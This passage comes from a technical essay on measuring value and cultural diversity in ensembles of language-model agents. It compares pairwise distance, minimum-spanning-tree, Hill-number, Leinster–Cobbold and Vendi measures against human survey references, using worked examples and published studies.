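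Comparing agents with people also requires the questions to measure the same thing in both. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) points out that theories such as Schwartz's rest on correlations between answers. When the paper compared models with people, neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the human correlations. This suggests that even the weakest level of invariance may fail between people and models. If the questions that measure religiosity in people don't correlate with each other in a model, a religiosity score for that model is hard to interpret.

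### Stability under wording, order and format

The same agent can give different answers depending on how it is asked. Czolgowski and Iyasele's review cites an experiment by Ceron and colleagues in which models' political answers shifted when the question was reworded or its options reordered. It also cites Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models were better at stating what percentage of a group would give each answer than at reproducing those percentages through repeated answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested seven models on 64 countries in eight languages and found that prompting in a country's own language modestly improved the match with that country.

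These effects can make agents look more or less diverse than they are. As an extreme case, suppose every agent runs on a model that always picks the first of four options. If the agents all see the options in the same order, they give the same answer. If the researcher shuffles the options separately for each agent, any two agents disagree three times out of four on average. Neither result reflects the agents' values. Shuffling is good practice in surveys of people because it stops the order from biasing the average, but it adds noise to a measure of the differences between agents.

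A better design is to ask every agent each question in the same set of wordings and orders, then average each agent's answers over the set. In the extreme case, all the agents would then have the same flat distribution, and the false diversity would vanish. The researcher can also check whether a single agent's answers vary across formats as much as the agents differ from one another. If they do, a ranking of ensembles means little.

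### From stated values to behaviour

People's values have some predictive power. Taras and colleagues cite reviews in which cultural values predicted work-related outcomes better than demographics or personality did. Muthukrishna and colleagues report that cultural distance predicts various psychological outcomes. Their comparisons included several measures of conduct, such as voluntary blood donation, the return of dropped wallets and the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats, who are immune from the fines. But those comparisons are between countries, so they don't show how well one person's answers predict what that person does.

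The evidence for agents is thinner. Xu and colleagues took the five-country ensembles with the lowest and highest survey diversity and had both vote on the 13 projects. The low-diversity ensemble concentrated its approvals on a few projects, while the high-diversity one spread them more widely, and the trend held on three backbone models. So survey diversity went along with diversity in a different task. But the two ensembles contained different countries, and Xu and colleagues say the result does not isolate the effect of diversity. Voting in this simulation also resembles answering a survey, because in both tasks the agent reads a short prompt and picks from a list.

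### How the choice of items can reverse a ranking

In this example, two ensembles have two agents each. Every agent answers three questions on four-point scales, about the importance of God, the importance of religion and whether incomes should be more equal. In the religious-split ensemble, the agents are two steps apart on each religious question and agree about incomes. In the economic-split ensemble, they agree on both religious questions and are three steps apart on incomes. The diversity score is the number of steps between the agents divided by the largest number possible.

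| Questions used | Religious split | Economic split | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4/9 = 0.44 | 3/9 = 0.33 | Religious |
| Drop the religion question | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/6 = 0.50 | Economic |
| Add a near-copy of the income question | 4/12 = 0.33 | 6/12 = 0.50 | Economic |
| Put incomes on a ten-point scale | 4/15 = 0.27 | 9/15 = 0.60 | Economic |

No agent has changed its mind. The religious split wins on the full set only because two of the three questions are about nearly the same thing. (In the last row, the economic agents are still at opposite ends of the income scale, now nine steps apart.)

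Real surveys mix scale lengths. The World Values Survey, for example, has both four-point and ten-point questions. The distance formula that Xu and colleagues use for their 223 questions squares the differences before adding them, so answers at opposite ends of a ten-point question add 81 to the sum, while answers at opposite ends of a four-point question add only 9. Dividing each difference by the range of its scale prevents this. Williams and colleagues make the equivalent correction when they compare variances.

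Correlated questions are harder to deal with. One option is to average within each topic and then across topics. In the example this gives 0.33 for the religious split and 0.50 for the economic one, and near-duplicate questions no longer matter. But someone has to choose the topics, and if God and religion counted as separate topics, the religious split would again score higher. Another option is to combine questions according to their correlations among people, which is roughly how the two-axis map was made. But the models may not share those correlations, and this method can discard the unusual combinations, such as being devout but never attending services, that make a population varied.

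No set of questions can be expected to be neutral, so it is more useful to test how much the result depends on the set. Muthukrishna and colleagues tested their index by keeping a random 10 to 90 percent of the questions, 10,000 times at each level, and comparing the scores with those from the full set. The same procedure would work for ensembles. In the three-question example, dropping one question reverses the ranking in two of the three cases, so the example does not support a firm ranking.

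### What a defensible choice must report

Individual answers to World Values Survey questions are the best default for comparing an ensemble with a human population, mainly because they preserve the disagreement within countries. Schwartz's values are more useful for designing agents that conflict in known ways. If the agents will take actions rather than answer questions, a task close to their intended use is a better measure than either.

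Whichever space the designer picks, the report should list the questions and give the reason for each exclusion. Xu and colleagues, for example, left out 37 questions because they concerned daily life rather than general values. The report should also explain how the designer converted answers to numbers, including how options were merged, how scale length was handled and how much weight each topic received. It should give the year of the human data, since an ensemble built in 2026 may differ from answers collected between 2017 and 2020 partly because people's values have changed.

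For the agents, the report should state the language, the wordings, the order of options and the number of repeated answers, and how much these make a single agent's answers vary. It should say whether each country is represented by a typical answer or a full distribution. It should also give the ranking of the ensembles under random subsets of the questions and under at least one other value space, including any cases where the ranking changes.

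## Average distance between agents

Once a designer has chosen the questions, the simplest measure of an ensemble's diversity is the average distance between its members' answers. Researchers already score teams this way in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The method in *System Neural Diversity* (2023) computes the distance between each pair of agents, puts the results in a matrix and reduces the matrix to one number. The paper acknowledges that any single number for such a complex property loses a lot of information. Xu and colleagues applied the idea to the survey answers of cultural agents, with two formulas for reducing the matrix to one number.

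### Pairs and trees

Write x_iq for agent i's answer to question q, given as an option number, and m_q for the number of options. The distance between agents i and j is

d_ij = √( Σ_q (x_iq − x_jq)² ) / √( Σ_q (m_q − 1)² )

where both sums cover the questions that both agents answered. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can take, so the distance runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for opposite ends of every scale. Pairwise diversity is the mean over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs:

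D_pair = (2 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ_{i<j} d_ij

Xu and colleagues report these values multiplied by 100.

The squaring makes distances larger than one might expect. If all the scales are equally long, two agents at opposite ends of a quarter of them and in full agreement on the rest are 0.5 apart, not 0.25. The formula also treats option numbers as positions on a scale, which makes no sense for unordered options, such as a choice between national goals. Zhang and colleagues score answers to such questions as either the same or different.

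The other formula uses only some of the distances. Picture the agents as villages and the distances between them as the lengths of possible roads. The minimum spanning tree is the shortest network that connects every village. To build it, start with the shortest road and keep adding the next shortest, skipping any road between villages that the network already connects. N villages need N − 1 roads, and structural diversity is the average length of those roads:

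D_tree = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ_{(i,j) in tree} d_ij

Suppose five agents form a bloc of three and a bloc of two, with a distance of 0 between agents in the same bloc and 1 between agents in different blocs. Six of the ten pairs are split between the blocs, so D_pair is 0.6. The tree has one edge of length 1 between the blocs and three edges of length 0 within them, so D_tree, the average edge length, is 0.25. If every agent were instead 0.6 away from every other, both measures would be 0.6. Xu and colleagues want to use the tree measure to give lower scores to ensembles whose pairwise score comes from the same disagreement repeated many times.

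The tree score can never exceed the pairwise score. The tree is the shortest network of N − 1 links that connects all N agents, and the average link length across all such networks equals the average distance between pairs of agents.

### Both measures on the town's question

The table shows the results of both formulas for the four ensembles that represent the town's residents on the question of closing the centre to cars. The middle column compares the agents' answer distributions P_i instead of their single answers.

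| Ensemble | D_pair, single answers | D_pair, distributions | D_tree, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.053 |
| Balanced | 0.439 | 0.439 | 0.053 |
| Two-camp | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.053 |
| Identical samplers (on average) | 0.305 | 0 | 0.046 |

For the mirror, the distances within the 190 pairs of agents add up to 183 steps. The average distance is therefore 183/190, or about 0.963 steps, which is 0.321 when divided by the three steps of the scale.

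The two-camp ensemble gets the highest pairwise score, although it omits the views of 45 percent of residents. On a single scale, average pairwise distance is always highest when half the group is at each end. *Polarization in Networks* (2020) proves that a family of measures designed to detect polarisation also peaks when two equal groups are as far apart as possible. So on one question, a high average distance doesn't show whether an ensemble is varied or merely split.

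Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, give a similar example with 16 points in a square. Placing four points on each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading all 16 evenly over the square gives only 0.71. They propose three axioms for a diversity measure: it should rise whenever any distance rises, change smoothly, and always rise when a duplicate is replaced with something new. Average distance fails the third axiom, which they call uniqueness. If one agent in the two-camp ensemble moves from "never" to the empty position "at weekends", the ensemble gains a new view, but its score falls from 0.526 to 0.523.

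Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that the uniqueness axiom, together with smoothness, makes a diversity score independent of which items have duplicates. The mirror and the balanced ensemble each have four distinct positions and 16 duplicates, so any measure that satisfies the axioms must score them equally, even though they hold those positions in very different proportions. That is reasonable if diversity means coverage, and Mironov and Prokhorenkova use the two words interchangeably. Proportions matter in a simulated survey, so average distance's failure to satisfy the uniqueness axiom isn't a serious fault there. Average distance also rewards extreme answers, which is a fault for either purpose.

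On one ordered question, the tree measure cannot distinguish between ensembles of the same size that span the same range. The shortest network runs along the scale from the lowest occupied position to the highest, so its length depends only on the range. The mirror, the balanced ensemble and the two-camp ensemble all span the whole scale, so each has a total length of 1 divided among 19 roads, which gives a score of 0.053. A panel with 19 agents for closing the centre every day and one for never closing it would get the same tree score, and a pairwise score of 0.1. The tree score also shrinks as agents are added within the same range, which makes it unsuitable for comparing ensembles of different sizes.

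Both measures work better with more questions, because agents can then differ in many directions. Five agents who keep to the same two camps on every question have a pairwise score of 0.6. The score is highest when they still give extreme answers but split into different camps from one question to the next, and it can then approach 0.775, the maximum for five agents.

Agents that answer at random also score well. On a long questionnaire, they would score about 53 if every question had four options and about 45 if every question had ten, both higher than the 44.07 that Xu and colleagues give for people. A higher score is therefore not always better, as Zhang and colleagues say of their own measure. Someone who wants a copy of the population should treat the human score as a target. In the town, two residents picked at random are 0.305 apart on average, so the two-camp ensemble overshoots the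 target by about 70 percent. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a method that scales the differences between agents until the team reaches a diversity score set by the designer.

A target is not enough either. The identical samplers' average score, 0.305, exactly matches the residents', although the agents have no lasting differences. The research on reinforcement learning avoids this problem by comparing distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one agent's distribution into another's. Two agents with the same distribution are at distance 0, however randomly they act. The middle column of the table also compares distributions, and it is the only column that gives the identical samplers a score of zero.

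### The static study

The static part of Xu and colleagues' study, in which every agent answers alone, covered 19 countries and 18 backbone models. Most of the systems have five agents, which in the main test again represent Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Applying the two formulas to each country's most common answers gives the human reference.

| Measure | Best system | Human reference | System as share of human |
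|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 36.12 | 44.07 | 82% |
| Tree | 29.60 | 39.37 | 75% |

Every system that ran on a single backbone fell short of the human reference. The percentages understate the shortfall because the distance formula ends with a square root. In squared distance, which is closer to how statisticians usually measure variation, the best system reached roughly two thirds of the human figure.

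Xu and colleagues scored every way of assigning one of the 18 models to each of the five countries, which makes 18⁵, or 1,889,568, systems. Because the agents don't interact, 90 sets of answers, one for each model in each country, are enough to score them all. Systems that mixed backbones came closer to the human score without reaching it, and some improved both diversity and alignment. But models also differ for reasons unrelated to culture. Five Chinese agents on five backbones would presumably disagree more than five on the same backbone, and without knowing how much more, we can't tell how much of the gain reflects better knowledge of the countries.

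The choice of countries made less difference. Xu and colleagues tested the three most advanced models in their set, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, with all 11,628 ways of choosing five countries from the 19. Most systems scored between 20 and 30. The three models' highest scores ranged from 29.2 to 35.5, all below the human score of 44.07. This comparison favours the models, because it uses the highest score for each model but a human score that may not be the highest.

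Xu and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 2 to 19 and, at each size, took the most diverse subset of countries. The gap to the human reference was fairly small for small groups and widened as the groups grew. They conclude that adding agents amplifies homogenisation.

The widening gap has a simpler explanation. The agents answer alone, so adding one cannot change the others. Every pair of countries belongs to equally many subsets of a given size, so the average over all subsets is the same at every size. The maximum, however, changes from the distance between the most distant pair in groups of two to the average of all 171 pairs in the only possible group of 19. The widening gap therefore suggests that the most distant agents are nearly as far apart as the most distant countries, while typical agents are much closer together than typical countries. This is still a shortcoming,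 but it doesn't show that larger ensembles become more uniform.

### How much of the score is chance

The scores come from sampled answers, so some of the distance between agents is random variation. Xu and colleagues' test of five Chinese agents on the same backbone gives an idea of how much. Across nine backbones, the pairwise score ranged from 4.57 to 15.21 and the tree score from 3.83 to 14.28.

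One might want to subtract these figures from the main results, but that would remove too much. If each agent's random variation is independent of the others', it is the squared distances that add up:

(observed distance)² ≈ (lasting distance)² + (random distance)²

Subtracting the noisiest backbone's 15.21 directly from 36.12 would leave 20.9, while subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves 32.8. For the backbone with the least random variation, the second correction turns 36.12 into 35.8. It lowers small scores more, so a score of 20 on the noisiest backbone would fall to 13. These figures are rough because a model might answer more consistently as a Chinese respondent than as a Bolivian one. Xu and colleagues treat the test only as a reference point and warn that a linear correction may be wrong.

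They argue that the noise strengthens their conclusion, because the models' lasting diversity must be lower than their raw scores, which are already below the human reference. This is right about the gap between models and humans, but the ranking of the systems is less reliable. Two backbones whose raw scores differ by a few points could change places after a correction for noise, since the random part of the score varies threefold between models.

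Asking each agent the same question several times would reduce this problem. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, each model answers every question 20 times. If an agent's usual answer matters, the most frequent of its 20 answers is a much better estimate of it than a single answer. If the whole distribution matters, a designer can use the 20 answers to estimate P_i and then compare the agents' distributions.

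### Why alignment does not predict diversity

Across the 18 single-backbone systems, the correlation between pairwise diversity and alignment was −0.12, although the two properties have a strict mathematical connection. The tree measure also gave a weak correlation.

Let h_i be the list of most common answers in agent i's country. The agent's alignment is A_i = 1 − d(x_i, h_i), which uses the same distance as before on a scale from 0 to 1. By the triangle inequality, the direct route between two agents is never longer than a detour through their countries' answers:

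d(x_i, x_j) ≤ d(x_i, h_i) + d(h_i, h_j) + d(h_j, x_j)

The first and last terms are the two agents' errors, 1 − A_i and 1 − A_j. The distance between the agents therefore exceeds the distance between the countries by at most the sum of these errors. The same argument with agents and countries exchanged shows that it cannot fall short by more than that sum either. Now average over all pairs. Every agent appears in equally many of them, so the average sum of two errors is twice the average error. If A is the ensemble's average alignment and D_human is the human reference, then

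|D_pair − D_human| ≤ 2(1 − A)

Perfect alignment forces the two diversity scores to be equal, but in practice alignment is too low for the limit to constrain them. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) applied the same alignment formula to 18 countries in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*. With a simple cultural prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.22 out of 100, and their tuned and more elaborately prompted versions averaged no more than 69.11. An alignment of 66 allows the diversity scores to differ by up to 68 points, so any diversity score is possible when the human reference is 44. To guarantee a difference of at most 8 points, about the shortfall of the best system, alignment would have to reach 96.

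Within the limit, the change in diversity depends on the direction of the agents' errors, whereas alignment measures only their size. If every agent errs towards the centre, diversity falls, and if every agent errs outwards by the same amount, it rises. If they all err in the same direction, the distances between them hardly change. In the earlier example of three countries with typical answers 1, 2 and 3, an ensemble in which every agent answers 2 has an alignment of 0.78. Its diversity is 0, compared with 0.44 for the countries, which is the largest difference the formula allows at that alignment.

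The evidence that alignment and diversity are uncorrelated is thin, however. With 18 systems, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.56 to 0.37, which is compatible with a fairly strong negative correlation or a moderate positive one. Models from the same developer probably resemble one another, so the 18 aren't fully independent. It is safer to conclude that nobody should use alignment as a substitute for diversity, which the mathematics supports without relying on the estimated correlation.

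Zhang and colleagues' results fit this reading. They found no significant correlation across the fine-tuned models, even though the trade-off appeared within every one of them. In one version of Gemma 2, alignment rose by only about two points while diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5. The tuned models had largely stopped varying their answers. People gave an average of 3.61 different answers per question, compared with 2.1 to 2.7 for the untuned models and 1.1 to 1.7 for the tuned ones. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time, regardless of persona, while 54 percent of people chose "trust somewhat".

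An ensemble could also match the human average distance perfectly and still make the wrong countries similar. Xu, Leng and colleagues compared the distance between each pair of simulated countries with the distance between the real ones. In the survey data, North America, Western Europe and Oceania form one cluster, and the other countries in their sample form another. The untuned model separated these clusters less clearly because it gave similar answers for some unrelated countries.

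### What the human score measures

The human reference depends heavily on the decision to represent each country by its most common answer. Consider two yes/no questions, each asked in two countries:

| Yes in country A | Yes in country B | Distance between most common answers | Difference in share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 55% | 0 | 0.35 |

The countries are counted as being as far apart as possible on the question where opinion is almost the same, and as identical on the question where it really differs. The 51–49 result is also unreliable. If 51 percent of a country would say yes, a random sample of 1,000 people shows a majority for no about one time in four.

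Errors of this kind don't reliably cancel. Suppose the share saying yes varied evenly from 0 to 100 percent across countries. Two countries would differ by 33 percentage points on average, but their most common answers would be opposite half the time. If the shares varied only between 40 and 60 percent, the average difference would be 7 points, and the most common answers would still be opposite half the time. The rule therefore makes countries look much further apart than they are on closely divided questions, and it removes all differences on questions where every country has the same majority. The net effect on the figure of 44.07 is unknown without the full survey distributions.

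Xu and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that the agent's idea of a typical Nigerian answer and the answer Nigerians most often give both represent prototypes. They concede that the match is imperfect, because a single sampled answer is a poor estimate of what a model considers typical, while a country's most common answer summarises many people.

The defence works for questions with a clear majority, where it would be unfair to compare an agent asked for the typical view with a full distribution of opinion. But a question that splits people 51–49 hardly has a typical view. A model that correctly believes two countries to be almost evenly divided could reasonably give the same answer for both. If their narrow majorities differ, it would lose as much as if it had missed a real cultural divide. Weak majorities may be common, since the most common answer accounted for only 49.98 percent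 of human answers in Zhang and colleagues' data. These questions could account for part of the gap between the models and the human reference. Xu and colleagues could check by recomputing the scores without any question on which a country's two leading answers are within sampling error of each other.

Using individual people as the reference would avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues take 80 respondents from each of 14 countries and compare pairs of people from different countries. The human score is 37.9, and the untuned models score between 17.5 and 31.2. The human score can't be compared with the 44.07 from Xu and colleagues because the questions and formula differ. It also reveals little about culture because it includes disagreement within countries, and two people from the same country may be almost as far apart. Agents that differed only by chance could also reach 37.9.

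*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) still treats the country as the unit, but represents it by the share of respondents who take the affirmative side on each topic. This gives a distance of 0.02 for the 51–49 example and 0.35 for the other. Williams and colleagues keep the full distribution of answers, which also distinguishes a country of moderates from one divided between extremes. To use either reference for an ensemble, the designer has to ask each agent the same question many times or run several agents per country. Either way, the designer also has to tell the agents to answer as individuals instead of giving the typical view.

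## Effective number of positions: diversity indices from ecology

The average distance between agents peaks when an ensemble splits into two opposite camps, so it doesn't show how many different views the agents hold. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want one figure for a forest that reflects both the number of species and how evenly common they are. They usually use an effective number, which is the number of equally common, wholly distinct species that would give the same diversity score. For an ensemble, the "species" are the positions on a question, and p_1, p_2 and so on are their shares in the ensemble distribution P_E.

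### From entropy to a count

The best-known index is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

which measures how uncertain we are about the answer of an agent picked at random. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out that answer, if we choose the questions well. Simpson's index, Σ p_i², is the probability that two answers drawn at random agree. Blau's index is 1 minus this.

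Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, points out that such indices are not themselves diversities. Sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight, but entropy rises only from 3 to 4 bits. (Blau's index barely moves, from 0.875 to 0.938.) His remedy is to work out how many equally common species would produce the index's value. If there are D of them, each has a share of 1/D, so the sum of the shares raised to some power q is D × (1/D)^q, or D^(1−q). Setting this equal to the actual sum and solving for D gives the Hill number of order q:

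D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 2 the formula gives 1 divided by Simpson's index. It is undefined at q = 1, where the exponent's denominator is zero, but its limit as q approaches 1 is e^H, which machine-learning researchers call perplexity.

If we split every position into two equal halves and count the halves as wholly distinct, the Hill number doubles. The sum Σ p_i^q becomes Σ 2(p_i/2)^q, which is 2^(1−q) times the old sum, and raising that factor to the power 1/(1−q) gives 2. Ratios between scores are therefore easy to interpret, since a score twice as high means twice as many effective positions. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) cites a theorem that only the Hill numbers have this property within a broad family of measures.

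### What q does to rare positions

Suppose an ensemble's shares across four positions are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. At q = 0 every share counts as 1, so the score is the number of positions, 4. At q = 1 the score is the exponential of the entropy, e^0.940, or 2.56. At q = 2 it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, 1/0.52, or 1.92. As q grows without limit, the score falls toward 1 divided by the largest share, 1/0.7, or 1.43.

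| Ensemble | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| Three equal positions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mirror | 4 | 3.13 | 2.74 | 2 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two-camp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of q therefore decides how much a minority view counts. If 19 agents agree and one dissents, the dissenter adds a full position at q = 0, 0.22 of a position at q = 1 and 0.10 at q = 2. The choice can also change a ranking. The ensemble in the first row scores higher than three equal positions at q = 0 and lower at q = 1. *Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) recommends plotting the score against q. An ensemble whose curve lies wholly above another's is more diverse however much weight minority views are given. Curves often cross, though. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed,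 they crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs.

Hill numbers measure egalitarian diversity, so the balanced ensemble ranks first. When one agent in the two-camp ensemble moves to the empty position "at weekends", the ensemble's q = 1 score rises from 2 to 2.35, as it should, whereas its average distance fell.

These indices work badly on whole questionnaires. If a position is a full set of answers to 223 questions, almost any five agents will hold five different positions and score 5. A designer can avoid this by averaging the entropies of the separate questions before converting to an effective number, or by using an index that accounts for how similar two sets of answers are.

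### When positions resemble one another

A Hill number treats "every day" and "at weekends" as no more similar than "every day" and "never". It also depends on how finely the positions are divided. In an example from Leinster and Cobbold, three species have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and biologists then reclassify the largest as two species of 0.3 each. The score at infinite q doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although the organisms are the same. Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, found the same problem in coronavirus data, where two official variant classifications gave different trends in diversity over time. It can also arise when a coder identifies positions in free text.

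The oldest of the common remedies is Rao's quadratic entropy,

Q = Σ p_i p_j d_ij

where d_ij is the distance between positions i and j. This is the expected distance between two answers drawn at random, so it is the average pairwise distance in another form, with each agent also compared to itself. On the town's question it gives 0.305 for the mirror, 0.417 for the balanced ensemble and 0.5 for the two-camp ensemble, and so it shares the preference for opposite camps.

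Leinster and Cobbold replace distances with similarities Z_ij, from 0 for wholly distinct positions to 1 for identical ones. They first calculate how ordinary each position is, meaning the average similarity between it and a randomly chosen answer:

(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

The diversity score is 1 divided by an average of these values, and q decides the kind of average:

D_q^Z = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

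If all positions are completely distinct, (Zp)_i is p_i and the formula gives the Hill number. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the score at q = 2 is 1/(1 − Q), which is Rao's index converted to an effective number. In the reclassification example, the score at infinite q is only 1.75 because the two new species have a similarity of 0.9.

The Vendi score uses the similarities differently. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, start with an N-by-N table K that holds the similarity of every pair of agents, with 1s on the diagonal. They divide K by N and compute its eigenvalues λ_i, which roughly speaking are the weights of the independent patterns in the table. The eigenvalues sum to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

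VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The similarity function must guarantee that no eigenvalue is negative, which some plausible-looking rules do not. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) extends the score to other values of q and proves that it equals the Hill number when different positions have nothing in common. In that case, the mirror's eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If similarity falls by a third with each step along the scale, they become 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02.

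| Ensemble (q = 1) | Wholly distinct positions | Leinster–Cobbold, similarity by steps | Vendi, similarity by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 3.13 | 1.48 | 2.23 |
| Balanced | 4 | 1.73 | 2.72 |
| Two-camp | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns use the same answers and similarities, but the Leinster–Cobbold index ranks the two-camp ensemble first and the Vendi score ranks it last. The reason is easiest to see at q = 2, where the Leinster–Cobbold index is 1 over the average similarity and the Vendi score is 1 over the average squared similarity. Squaring lowers a similarity of 2/3 to 4/9, so the Vendi score counts positions that are close but not identical as more different than the Leinster–Cobbold index does.

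The Leinster–Cobbold and Vendi scores also differ when agents answer several questions. Suppose four agents answer two yes/no questions, and similarity is the share of questions on which a pair agrees. In one ensemble, two agents say yes to both questions and two say no to both. In another, each agent gives a different combination of answers. The average similarity is 0.5 in both ensembles, so Rao's index is the same for both, and the Leinster–Cobbold score is 2 for both. The Vendi score is 2 for the first ensemble and 2.83 for the second. Friedman and Dieng count this sensitivity to correlations as a main advantage. It matters for values because panels can differ in whether views on religion predict views on taxes.

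The ranking still depends on the similarity function. Suppose neighbouring positions on the town's scale have similarity r, positions two steps apart r², and the two ends r³. At q = 2, the balanced ensemble has a higher Leinster–Cobbold index than the two-camp one if r is below 2/3, and a lower index if r is above 2/3. The designer can't get r from a survey. Leinster and Cobbold found a similar reversal among rainforest butterflies. When they treated all species as distinct, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every q, but when they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse for q above about 1.

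They accept that this makes diversity subjective, because a community can be genetically varied but functionally uniform, and the user must say which kind of variety matters. That is a good answer for a biologist studying butterflies, but a developer reporting on its own ensemble has more reason to pick a function that makes the ensemble look good. The developer should therefore fix the function before collecting the answers and also report results for at least one other function.

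Converting average distances to effective numbers can also make the gap between two groups look smaller or larger. In Xu and colleagues' study, the best single-backbone system reaches 82 percent of the human reference's average distance. If we convert both distances to the q = 2 Leinster–Cobbold score, the system has 1.41 effective members out of five and the human reference has 1.54, which puts the system at 91 percent of the human score.

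### Diversity within agents and between them

The mirror and the identical samplers have the same ensemble distribution, so both have a total diversity of 3.13. We can distinguish them by treating each agent as a site in a landscape and borrowing ecologists' terms. Gamma is the diversity of the whole region, alpha is the average diversity of its sites, and beta is the variation between sites.

Shannon entropy gives the cleanest split. Let H_γ be the entropy of P_E, and let H_α be the weighted average of the agents' own entropies, w_1 H(P_1) + … + w_N H(P_N). The difference, H_β = H_γ − H_α, is the amount we learn about an answer by being told which agent gave it. Converting all three to effective numbers turns the sum into a product:

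γ = α × β

Alpha is the effective number of positions a typical agent wavers between. Beta is the effective number of distinct agents. Jost shows that beta is 1 when all agents have the same distribution of answers and reaches N when N equally weighted agents have no answers in common.

| Ensemble | Total (γ) | Within agents (α) | Between agents (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 3.13 | 1 | 3.13 |
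| Identical samplers | 3.13 | 3.13 | 1 |
| Ten agents waver between 1 and 2, ten between 3 and 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

High alpha isn't a defect when each agent is supposed to represent a whole country, because the agent should then vary its answers about as much as the country's people do. In the earlier example of two countries where 60 and 40 percent say yes, treating the countries as the sites gives the human population a total of 2, an alpha of 1.96 and a beta of 1.02. Two agents that always give their country's majority answer also have a total of 2, but their alpha is 1 and their beta is 2.

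That may be hard for language models after post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses to each prompt from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3. The average Vendi score of a set of 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished versions. In the version trained to reason step by step, one of the largest losses was on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. The model's responses to those prompts still contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether they reflected several stances or mere incoherence. Alpha has the same problem, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that faithfully represents a divided country from one with no settled answer.

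Splitting entropy also avoids a flaw in the cultural fixation index, which is built on Blau's index. Suppose the people of one country spread evenly over answers 1 to 5 on a ten-point question, and those of another over answers 6 to 10. The two countries share no answers, yet the fixation index is only 0.11, because Blau's index is close to its maximum within each country. Beta is 2, the maximum for two countries. Jost makes the same argument with two bird communities that share no species but are 99 percent similar by a ratio of this kind.

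Jost also warns against splitting Simpson's index into alpha and beta when the sites have unequal weights, because alpha then has several competing definitions. This rules out the split for ensembles weighted by population. Unequal weights also lower the maximum beta. If agents for China, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand never agreed on anything, beta would be 5 under equal weights and 2.55 under population weights.

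### Why one answer per agent is not enough

If you ask each of the identical samplers once, you might get ten answers for position 1, six for position 2, three for position 3 and one for position 4, the same counts as from the mirror. With only one answer each, all the agents look perfectly consistent, so alpha is 1 and the formula attributes all the diversity to differences between agents.

Asking the same question a second time is enough to distinguish the two ensembles. Every agent in the mirror gives the same answer again. A sampler repeats its previous answer with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 36.5 percent, which is also how often it agrees with any other sampler. If agents agree with their own earlier answers no more often than with one another's, they have no lasting differences on that question.

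Estimating beta takes more answers, because a few answers understate how much an agent varies. The samplers' true beta is 1, but with one answer from each, the estimate is typically about 2.9. It falls to about 1.9 with two answers each, 1.4 with five and 1.08 with twenty. A researcher can measure this bias by shuffling all the answers among the agents and computing beta again. Only the excess over the shuffled figure is evidence of diversity between agents.

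Repeated answers also show the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Xu and colleagues sampled the commercial models at a temperature of 1.0 but the Qwen and Llama models at 0.6. If the samplers in the town ran at 0.6 instead of 1.0, their total would drop from 3.13 to about 2.5, and at 0 they would all choose position 1, while the mirror would not change. Temperature could therefore explain some of the differences Xu and colleagues found between backbones, but one answer per question is not enough to tell how much.

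Their budgeting simulation asked every agent 20 times, which is enough to roughly separate differences between agents from variation within each agent. But they reported only the vote totals across all agents, so the wider spread of votes in their high-diversity ensemble could come from agents with different priorities or from agents that voted differently from round to round.

### Bringing in a human sample

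An effective number of 3.13 doesn't tell us whether an ensemble is diverse enough. The simplest comparison is a ratio:

R = (effective number of the ensemble) / (effective number of a human sample of the same size)

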